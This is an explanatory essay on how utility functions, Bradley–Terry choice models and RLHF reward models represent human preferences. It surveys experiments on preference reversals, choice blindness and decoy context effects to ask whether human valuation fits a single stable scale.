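# How people represent value and make choices, and what this means for utility functions in AI reward models

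## Utility functions, choice probabilities and reward models

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what people want and to predict what they will choose. AI developers fit something very similar, called a reward model, which gives an AI system's outputs a numerical score. They train the reward model on judgements from annotators, people they pay to compare or rate outputs, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

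In both cases a single number represents how much a person values something. Mathematicians, economists and psychologists spent several decades working out what such a number could mean and what people would have to be like for it to exist, and reward models rely on their answers.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose a person picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Any numbers that rank tea above coffee and coffee above milk describe her choices, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 0 and −8. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility function is ordinal. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" argued that choices could never support more than an ordinal utility function.

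Knowing the order of someone's preferences is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person can have either a certain coffee or a coin toss between tea and milk. With the first set of numbers, the toss is worth 2 on average, the same as the coffee. With the second, the toss is worth 46 on average and the coffee is worth 0. Both sets rank the drinks in the same order, but they give different results for the gamble, so ranking risky options by their average utility requires numbers whose spacing is also meaningful. A utility function with meaningful spacing is called cardinal. Cardinal utility is usually compared to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but if the change from Monday to Tuesday is bigger than the change from Tuesday to Wednesday on one scale, it is also bigger on the other.

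The philosopher Frank Ramsey realized in 1926 that gambles could be used to measure the spacing between a person's utilities, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in the 1940s. If milk has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, we can find the utility of coffee by offering the person either coffee for certain or a lottery that gives tea with probability $p$ and milk otherwise, and varying $p$ until she does not care which she gets. If that happens at $p = 0.7$, coffee has a utility of 0.7.

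The method works only for someone whose preferences hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what that takes. In plain words, their conditions (the axioms of expected utility theory) are these:

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and the same goes for indifference.
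- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is better than B and some other lottery between them is worse.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery with A among its prizes is at least as good as the same lottery with B in A's place.
- Reduction: only the overall chance of each prize matters, so a lottery that pays out in tickets for another lottery is worth the same as a single lottery with the same final odds.

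They proved that a person's preferences meet all of these conditions if and only if ranking lotteries by the average of some utility function reproduces her whole ranking. They also proved that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The result applies only to people who meet its conditions, and it does not show that anyone does. If someone ranks coffee between milk and tea but prefers coffee to every lottery between milk and tea, the method cannot assign coffee a number. A person who does meet the conditions chooses as if she were maximising the average of some function, but she need not compute or store that function. On this view, utilities summarise facts about what she would choose and are not "little numbers written in the head", to use the textbook's phrase about degrees of belief.

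A choice does not always reveal a preference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who takes an apple over a banana because she wrongly believes the banana is made of wax. Her choice does not show that she likes apples better than bananas. Someone who is indifferent may also pick one at random, and an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell her apart from someone with a firm preference.

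### From preferences to choice probabilities

A person offered the same two options twice may choose differently the second time, which the axioms don't allow. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option produces an internal value that varies from moment to moment around a fixed average, and that the person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. Economists call models of this kind random utility models. Thurstone assumed that the variation follows a normal distribution, so the probability of choosing A over B rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as A's average value increases relative to B's.

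A slightly different distribution for the noise leads to the formula that reward models use. If each option's noise follows an extreme value distribution (a lopsided relative of the bell curve), the chance of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two options and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to work on chess by Ernst Zermelo in 1928, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. They add that Thurstone's version and this one usually give very similar results when fitted to data, so little hangs on the exact shape of the noise.

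The Bradley–Terry model implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at odds of 3 to 1, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Choice data can show that this prediction is wrong.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that extends choice probabilities from pairs to sets of any size. Each option has a fixed positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all available options. With two options, and with $e^r$ as the weight of each, the rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

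Two conditions on choice follow, and both come up constantly in research on how people decide. The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that adding a third option leave the odds between the first two unchanged. Regularity requires that adding an option never make an existing option more likely to be chosen. (Some textbooks also use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom about lotteries, which is a different condition.)

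Any model that gives each option one fixed number and chooses by Luce's rule must satisfy both IIA and regularity. Suppose A and B have weights $a$ and $b$, and a third option C is added with positive weight $c$. The probability of choosing A falls from $a/(a+b)$ to $a/(a+b+c)$, and the probability of choosing B falls from $b/(a+b)$ to $b/(a+b+c)$, so regularity holds. The odds between A and B stay at $a/b$ because the denominators cancel, so IIA holds too. For example, if A has weight 2 and B and C each have weight 1, adding C lowers A from 67% to 50% and B from 33% to 25%, which keeps the odds at 2 to 1.

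Luce's rule with fixed weights implies IIA, so a clear violation of IIA rules out the rule for any choice of weights. Luce also proved the converse, that if every option has some chance of being chosen and the odds between two options never depend on what else is available, then some set of fixed weights reproduces the choice probabilities. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out this result.

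Every random utility model satisfies regularity, because a new option leaves the other values unchanged and is chosen only when its own value is highest. It may take a larger share of A's choices than of B's, which violates IIA, but it cannot make either more likely to be chosen. A violation of regularity is therefore evidence against all models in which options have fixed values plus noise. Experimenters have reported violations of both IIA and regularity. One way to account for such behaviour is to drop the assumption that people choose from the full menu. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) analyses a two-stage process in which a person first narrows the options to a shortlist and then chooses from it according to the options' weights. A new option can raise an old one's chances by changing which options make the shortlist.

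### How developers fit a reward model

Nathan Lambert describes the standard procedure for collecting preference data in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. A language model gives two answers to a prompt, such as a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue, and an annotator marks the better one. In some interfaces, the annotator also rates how much better it is. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but the researchers still reduced each rating to a binary signal for training, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

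The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. It produces a score $r_c$ for the answer the annotator chose and a score $r_r$ for the one she rejected. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a predicted probability of her choice, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

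$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over many thousands of such pairs. Economists have long used the same calculation to study consumers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as maximum likelihood estimation of a binary logit model, where the options are pieces of AI output instead of goods.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.2. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8) = 1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer A 69% of the time. If she does, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If she picks B, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes more than twice as hard to narrow the gap, because the model had assigned that choice only a 31% probability.

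Adding 100 to both scores makes them 102.0 and 101.2, but the gap is still 0.8, so the prediction is still 69% and the loss is unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, just as 20 degrees means nothing until someone says where zero is. A developer could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. This means the data don't show that a good poem with a score of 3 is worth more than a good tax explanation with a score of 2.

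Doubling the scores, however, widens the gap to 1.6 and raises the prediction to 83%. The spacing of the scores is therefore meaningful, but it comes from how often annotators disagree, rather than from choices between lotteries as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. A 69–31 split corresponds to a gap of 0.8, and a 99–1 split to a gap of about 4.6. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone will pick the clean one, so the fitted gap will be large even if nobody cares much about the typo. Meta's developers tried to use strength of preference directly in their Llama 2 model by adding a margin to the loss when annotators expressed a stronger preference. According to Lambert, they dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

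The next stage of RLHF relies heavily on these distances. Developers train the AI system to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions are designed for this kind of averaging over uncertain outputs. RLHF therefore uses scores inferred from rates of disagreement as if they were utilities inferred from gambles, but the fitting procedure does not establish that the two scales match.

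### What the procedure assumes about people

An annotator with no view on which of two poems is better must still choose one unless the interface allows ties, and her choice looks like any other in the data. The procedure assumes that she had a preference to report, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions behavioural economists who argue that preferences do not exist as such, and that the word is a convenient label for a mixture of psychological dispositions, perceived norms and felt duties.

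The formula also assumes that each answer to a given prompt has one score, regardless of the wording of the instructions, the order of the answers on the screen or the quality of the rival answer. As Lambert observes, a label shows only that the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown, and every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Developers treat many such labels as evidence of a score that stays the same in every comparison.

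Giving each answer a single score also forces the modeled preferences to be transitive. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how people's preferences can be intransitive when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, most annotators might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. No three scores can fit all three majorities, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C.

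The model treats whatever the scores leave unexplained as random error. Random error averages out with enough labels, but a consistent bias does not. If annotators favour longer answers regardless of content, the fitted scores count length as value. The model also treats differences between annotators as random error. A hundred annotators who each choose A 69% of the time produce the same score gap of 0.8 as a group in which 69 always choose A and 31 always choose B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot recover the mix of annotator types, and that recovering it requires rankings of three or more answers.

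Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation rather than a law of nature, but he is harsher about the theory underneath. RLHF relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify a single numerical reward. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert holds that essentially none of the theorem's conditions are met: preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions that the reward reduces to one. He lists these problems without estimating their size, which matters a great deal. A small departure from the conditions might make a reward model slightly less accurate, while a large one might mean that there is no stable quantity for it to measure.

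For developers to trust a reward model on everything a system might write, the model needs a unified utility representation. This is a single scale on which every option a person may face has a value that does not depend on how the option is presented or what the alternatives are. Does human valuation meet the conditions for such a scale closely enough for developers to base reward models on it?

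## How the way of asking shapes the preference

A unified utility representation requires a person's values to stay the same however the question is asked. If she values one gamble above another, she should choose it when offered both and also name a higher price for it. Psychologists have tested this for more than fifty years, and in many experiments people's rankings change with the question. The usual explanation, called preference construction, is that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling one they already hold.

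### Choosing and pricing gambles

The best-known test comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They paired gambles that paid about the same on average. In each pair, the "P bet" offered a high probability of a modest win, and the "$ bet" offered a lower probability of a large one. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. In one version they played for points, which the experimenters converted into money. One of the pairs was:

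- P bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and 1 chance in 36 of losing 100 (average payout 386).
- $ bet: 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 chances in 36 of losing 150 (average payout 385).

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the P bet over the $ bet all three times he saw the pair. He then priced each bet three times, giving 400 points each time for the P bet and 500, 650 and 550 for the $ bet. No single utility function fits these answers. His choices imply that the P bet has the higher utility, but if he prefers more points to fewer, his final prices imply that the $ bet does, because he valued it at 550 points and the P bet at 400.

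Someone could exploit these answers by selling him the $ bet for 550 points, letting him swap it for the P bet, and buying the P bet back for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer and hold no bet, and the cycle could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students who played for money and pressed them about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this trading cycle. Two refused to change any, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

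In a larger experiment with imaginary stakes, 127 of 173 students (73%) later put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but putting a higher price on the P bet, was rare. Participants rated their preference for the chosen bet just as strong when their prices later contradicted the choice as when their prices agreed with it, so indifference doesn't explain the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

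The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless experiments had caused the reversals. In 1979 they repeated the test with real payments and tighter controls, but reversals still followed about 70% of P-bet choices among paid participants and 56% among unpaid ones. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) reports that many experimenters have since found the effect easy to replicate and hard to eliminate.

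### Construction or noise

Could the random error that reward models assume produce preference reversals too? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea. Suppose participants truly prefer the P bet with probability $p$, and report the opposite of their true preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let $a$ be the share of answers that favour the P bet both times, $b$ the share that choose the P bet but price the $ bet higher, $c$ the share that do the reverse, and $d$ the share that favour the $ bet both times. The error rates then cancel out:

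$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

In the large experiment, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But $p(1-p)$ can never exceed 0.25, so this model cannot fit the data whatever the error rates are.

Errors can also be more complex, and Loomes and Pogrebna give an example in which noise alone looks like a systematic reversal. Suppose someone picks each bet half the time when offered both. On average she values both at the same sum of money, but her judgements of the $ bet vary more. When she chooses between a bet and a somewhat larger sum, she still takes the $ bet 27% of the time, but the P bet only 7% of the time. The chance that she prefers the $ bet to the money, the money to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet is $0.27 \times 0.93 \times 0.5$, or about 12.6%. The chance of the opposite cycle is $0.5 \times 0.07 \times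 0.73$, or about 2.6%. An experimenter who asked each question once would be nearly five times as likely to see the first cycle as the second, even though her average values are consistent.

To get around this problem, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated each person's average values from many answers. They gave 184 people a $ bet with a 25% chance of £50 and a P bet with an 80% chance of £12. Each person chose between each bet and eight sure amounts, four times per amount. The researchers inferred a bet's value from how often the person chose it. Each person also chose directly between the two bets eight times. Finally, they stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider, under a payment rule that rewarded accurate answers. The table compares the two ways of measuring value.

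| | Inferred from choices | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the $ bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of the P bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People who mostly chose the P bet but valued the $ bet more | 12 | 117 |
| People who mostly chose the $ bet but valued the P bet more | 1 | 1 |

Of the 184 people, 85 chose the P bet all eight times, even though it could never pay more than £12 and they typically valued the $ bet at more than that.

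People seem to price bets in one consistent way and choose between them in another, rather than using a single noisy value for both. The strongest evidence is in the correlations. People who stated a high value for one $ bet also stated a high value for a different $ bet, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between a person's stated value for a $ bet and the value inferred from that person's choices was only 0.17. If both tasks measured the same value with random error, errors large enough to reduce the second correlation to 0.17 should have lowered the first one too.

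Noise may also play a part. Collins and James (2015) explain preference reversals by random choice and the method of asking together. Loomes and Pogrebna find that most people's choices, taken alone, fit a consistent ranking, but their results don't show whether choices or valuations are right, and they decline to say that choices reveal "true" preferences. This consistency is encouraging for reward models, which developers usually fit to choices. But a dataset containing only choices can look consistent and still disagree with the values the same people would give each option if asked.

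### Why different questions get different answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for everything else, but not far enough. The student's P bet could win him 400 points, which was already close to its average payout of 386. For his $ bet, he would have had to come down from 1,600 to 385. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In another experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the amounts people could win predicted which bet they priced higher but not which they chose, while the amounts they could lose predicted their choices but not their prices.

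Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic turned this into a more general theory in 1988. They proposed that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, and called this scale compatibility. Money therefore counts for more when people set a price than when they choose. They also argued that people tend to choose the option that is better on the most important attribute, because that is an easy reason to give. In one of their problems, a road safety programme costing $55 million would hold annual deaths to 500, and another costing $12 million would hold them to 570. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives at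 the original costs.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends this result to other kinds of question. People more often favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose between two options, or judged how strongly they preferred one, than when they named a price or filled in a value that would make the options equally attractive. Ratings fell in between. Annotators who rate two AI answers separately might therefore rank them differently from annotators who choose between them.

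Researchers still disagree about exactly why preferences reverse. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, trace reversals mainly to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large win, and Loomes and Pogrebna agree about those bets. But Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also thought people underpriced P bets, whereas Loomes and Pogrebna found that people slightly overpriced them relative to their choices. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) report data that contradict the 1988 theory. They argue that changing the question changes the process by which people judge a gamble, rather than just the weights they give its attributes.

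**Choosing and rejecting.** Compatibility also implies that choosing an option and rejecting one may give different results. Eldar Shafir proposed in 1993 that people look for good features when choosing and bad features when rejecting. He described two parents in a custody dispute, one average in every respect and the other with striking strengths and weaknesses. Some participants decided which parent should get custody, and others decided which should be denied it. If the two questions were equivalent, the share awarding custody to a given parent and the share denying it to that parent should add up to 100%. For the parent with striking strengths and weaknesses, they added up to 119%.

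Two large projects reran Shafir's original problem and failed to reproduce this result. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, also got no effect from the original wording, but argue that the descriptions had gone out of date. People they asked to rate the parents' attributes now counted several that had been neutral, such as average working hours, in a parent's favour. They wrote two new versions to fit current ratings and preregistered both studies. In the first, 71% awarded custody to the parent with striking features and 57% denied it to the same parent, a total of 128%. The total in the second was 119%. Careless answers can't explain the first result, since random answering pulls both figures towards 50% and both were above it. The effect seems real, but it depends on finely balanced descriptions, and independent teams have yet to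 show how common it is without them.

**Seeing options together or alone.** Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that people's valuations can also depend on whether they see the alternatives. He asked participants to price two second-hand music dictionaries, one like new with 10,000 entries and the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the smaller and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number has little influence until they can compare it with another dictionary's, whereas a torn cover is obviously bad on its own.

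In 1998 Hsee found similar reversals with tableware and ice cream, and a team led by Andrew Vonasch reported a mostly successful replication in 2023. These results matter for RLHF because an annotator typically compares two answers, while a user usually reads one. An attribute that is hard to judge alone, such as the completeness of a technical answer, may influence the annotator more than the user. The annotator isn't necessarily wrong, since she may have learned something useful from the comparison.

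**Arbitrary anchors.** Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products, including wine and a computer keyboard, for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than those with below-median numbers, depending on the product. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness" because an irrelevant number sets the general level of someone's prices, but her prices for related goods keep a sensible order.

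Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that the same kind of anchor had only a very weak effect on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated one of Ariely's experiments, in which participants said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A larger study with wine, published in 2020, found no effect. But a Swedish team replicated the effect in 2010, and a 2021 meta-analysis of pricing studies found a moderate effect on average. Anchors probably do move prices in some settings, but the doubling in the original study is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

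Another study supports the other half of the claim, that order is more stable than level. Mellers and colleagues varied the set of gambles that people judged, so that either low or high average payouts were more common. This changed the spacing of people's judgements but had little effect on how they ranked the gambles. However, the ranking did change when people rated the gambles' attractiveness instead of pricing them.

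Eric Johnson and Elke Weber developed query theory to explain how a question can change a preference through memory. On their account, people answer by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "why should I keep this?" and "why should I take the money?" Whichever question they ask first brings up more reasons, because recalling one set of reasons makes the other harder to recall. The way a choice is framed affects which question people ask themselves first.

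In a 2007 experiment, Johnson and two colleagues gave some participants a mug and asked what they would sell it for. Others had no mug and chose between a mug and various amounts of money. Owners usually ask for more than choosers will give up, a gap that economists call the endowment effect. Owners tended to list reasons to keep the mug first, while choosers started with reasons to take the money. When the experimenters made people list their reasons in the opposite order, the gap largely disappeared. Because the experimenters changed the order themselves, this is better evidence than a correlation between thoughts and prices. But writing down reasons may itself change how people decide, and most tests of this explanation come from the researchers who proposed it and their collaborators, so it has less independent replication than preference reversals do.

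### What people know about their own reasons

If people build preferences as they answer, they may not know how they did it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this in 2005. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter gave participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why they chose it. On three trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the switch at once on only 13% of these trials. Including everyone who later said that something had seemed wrong raised the figure to no more than 26%.

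The participants who did not notice the swap explained a choice they had not made. Some pointed to features that only the substituted face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers found no clear difference in detail, emotion or certainty between these explanations and those for real choices. They later ran a similar experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers detected no more than about a third of the swaps.

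The researchers called this choice blindness. It shows that a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence of why someone made a choice, which matters for anyone who collects written justifications alongside preference labels. Researchers have since tried similar swaps on annotators. The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, because a participant might have had a real preference between two strangers' faces and forgotten which one she picked, or been too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake.

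### Discovered and inherent preferences

Plott accepted that reversals happen but disagreed about what they mean. His *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that people have stable preferences but have to find out what they are. Under this hypothesis, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and their choices become more consistent with practice, feedback and real stakes. Surveys and one-off experiments therefore test people before they have learned what they want. Plott's *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* also gives a practical reason for keeping the theory. Direct tests can reject it, but no alternative accomplishes as much.

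Some evidence supports him. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu put people who reversed their preferences through the trading cycle, taking money from them each time, and the reversals faded after a few rounds. Collins and James note that James Cox and Grether also reduced the number of reversals in experiments with repeated auctions.

People can become more consistent without discovering a preference, though. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that bidders in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the prices they had just seen. With different prices, they would have learned different values. Ariely's students were also consistent, but around a level that came from their social security numbers. A fair test of Plott's view would be to give people different starting points and check whether experience brings them to the same values. Annotators also lack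 most of the conditions his hypothesis requires, because they rarely live with the consequences of their choices.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar whose own experiments helped establish preference construction, argued in 2008 that the field had taken the idea too far and that people also have inherent preferences, lasting dispositions to like some things and not others. A person can be disposed to like something she has never encountered, and the preference shows once she tries it. Experiments tend to hide these preferences because they use unfamiliar options described by two or three attributes, so participants have to rely mostly on comparing the options.

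Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, tested whether experience makes comparisons matter less. Participants recruited online chose between small jobs, such as counting shapes in three pictures of 16 objects or in two pictures of 24. In some parts of the experiment they then had to do the job they had picked, so they could learn which kind they disliked. Even after this experience, adding a third job changed their preferences between the first two. Liu and Trueblood suggest that people had learned how much they cared about difficulty and length, but still judged each job against the others on offer. The shifts ran in the opposite direction to the usual ones, which makes it harder to say how far the result generalises. If their reading is right, people can have a stable preference for shorter or easier work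 without having a fixed value for each job.

Simonson's point still matters for reward models, because some preferences stay the same however the question is asked. Nobody needs to construct a preference for a correct sum over an incorrect one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose checking whether annotators give the same answer at different times, under equivalent wordings and with the options in a different order. Someone who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. But if her answer depends on wording or screen position, it reflects a bias that repeating the comparison in the same format would not reveal. Ghafouri and colleagues expect comparisons with a clear difference in quality to pass these checks more often than questions about harm, political neutrality or other contested values.

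## How other options in the set change a choice

Adding a third option can change a person's preference between the first two, even when the question stays the same. Researchers call this a context effect. They have mostly studied three kinds, the attraction, compromise and similarity effects, and disagree about how often these occur outside the laboratory tasks that first produced them.

### Three places to put a third option

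Suppose a shopper is choosing between two bikes that differ only in weight and price. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) uses a diagram of such a choice to define the three effects. The horizontal axis shows lightness and the vertical axis shows cheapness, so a bike is better the further right or the higher it is. Bike A is light but expensive, so it is at the lower right. Bike B is heavy but cheap, so it is at the upper left. The effect of adding a third bike depends on where it falls in the diagram.

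- **Attraction effect.** The third bike is just below and to the left of A, so it is slightly heavier and slightly more expensive than A but still lighter than B. A is better in both respects, while B is better only on price. Hardly anyone buys the new bike, but more people now choose A. The new bike is called the decoy, A the target and B the competitor.
- **Compromise effect.** The third bike is far beyond A, much lighter and much more expensive. A is now the middle option and gains on B.
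- **Similarity effect.** The third bike is very close to A, a little lighter and a little more expensive, so neither is clearly better. It takes customers mainly from A, so B gains on A. Researchers call B the target here because it is the option that benefits.

Amos Tversky described the similarity effect in 1972. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982, and Itamar Simonson reported the compromise effect in 1989.

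In *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) estimated the sizes of the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. They reanalysed an experiment in which 48 people chose between consumer products such as notebook computers. They looked only at choices of the target or the competitor, so a 50% share for the target would mean no effect. The 95% interval for the target's share was 60% to 66% with an attraction decoy and 54% to 63% with a compromise decoy. For the similarity effect it was 49% to 59%, so that effect may have been absent. The similarity effect was clearer in another experiment, where people judged which rectangle had the largest area and the interval was 51% to 58%.

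### What a decoy does to a utility model

These effects matter for utility functions. Suppose, for example, that 100 people choose between A and B, and 50 choose each. Another 100 people choose among A, B and a decoy that is similar to A but slightly worse. Of these, 60 choose A, 38 choose B and 2 choose the decoy.

The odds of choosing A over B have risen from 1:1 to 60:38, or about 1.6:1, which violates IIA. A's share has also risen from 50% to 60% even though people had more options, which violates regularity.

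A logit model, which applies Luce's rule, would turn these odds into the following gaps in score:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{50}{50} = 0 \quad \text{without the decoy}, \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{60}{38} \approx 0.46 \quad \text{with it}.$$

Under the model, the second result implies that A gained 0.46 in utility relative to B, although neither option has changed. If both groups are fitted together, the best-fitting utility gap is $\ln(110/88) \approx 0.22$. That gap predicts that 56% of people will choose A without the decoy, which is too high, and that 54% will choose it with the decoy, which is too low.

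Group data can violate IIA even when nobody's values depend on context. Suppose half of all shoppers always buy the lightest bike, which is A, and the other half always buy the cheapest, which is B. If the shop adds a bike that is slightly lighter and more expensive than A, everyone who would have bought A buys the new bike, and B keeps all its customers. The odds of choosing A over B fall from even to zero, although every shopper has kept the same values. Katsimpokis and colleagues cite work by Wesley Hutchinson, Wagner Kamakura and John Lynch, who showed in 2000 that hidden groups of this kind can produce apparent context effects.

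However, differences between people cannot explain a violation of regularity. If adding an option never makes any individual more likely to choose A, it can't raise the average probability of choosing A across individuals either. The attraction effect is therefore the most serious of the three for models with fixed values, provided the decoy raises the target's share of all choices and not just its share relative to the competitor.

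### Numbers, pictures and real products

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found violations of regularity, but only under narrow conditions. In one of their experiments, people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33, and 21% chose the $33 gamble. When the options also included a 28% chance of winning $30, which is obviously worse than the same chance of $33, 37% chose the $33 gamble. Adding the $30 gamble made almost no difference when participants saw the chances as shaded areas on a wheel instead of as percentages. In that case, 34% chose the $33 gamble without the $30 gamble present and 35% chose it with the $30 gamble present.

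Across 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five cases that described every attribute with numbers alone. They found it in two of the five cases that combined numbers with pictures or words, and in none of the 27 where people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without numbers. Adding a bruised apple did not make people more likely to choose a good apple over an orange. Adding diluted grape Kool-Aid seemed to put people off the normal grape drink. Its share fell from 53% to 39%, although the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Researchers call this kind of drop a repulsion effect.

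Some of these studies were small, with as few as 68 people, but another team reached a similar conclusion. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts to produce the effect with 23 kinds of product and got only 11 reliable results, significantly fewer than expected from the studies' statistical power. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

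Huber, Payne and Puto argued in a reply the same year that the attraction effect can disappear when people don't see that the decoy is worse than the target, or when they regard the decoy as a serious alternative. For example, someone who likes ginger mints won't treat them as an inferior version of spearmint.

Experimenters can easily mistake a popular option for a decoy if they don't ask people to compare it directly with the target. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) asked people to make this comparison between scarf fabrics. Of the 1,449 people who passed an attention check, 577 preferred the supposed decoy to the target, and another 100 could not decide.

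But this does not explain every failure. Brendl and colleagues also designed decoys that almost nobody wanted, such as a logo with unevenly spaced letters, and these still reduced the target's share. In their experiments, the effect depended on the kind of attribute. They found attraction effects in photographs without any numbers when people could see the attribute as an amount, such as the size of a bottle. The effect reversed for attributes such as colour, shape or typeface, which have no natural scale from less to more.

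| Options | What people saw | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | Picture quality as a number | 33% | 57% | Frederick and colleagues |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% | Frederick and colleagues |
| Olive oil, large bottle as target | Size and fill level in a photo | 43% | 70% | Brendl and colleagues |
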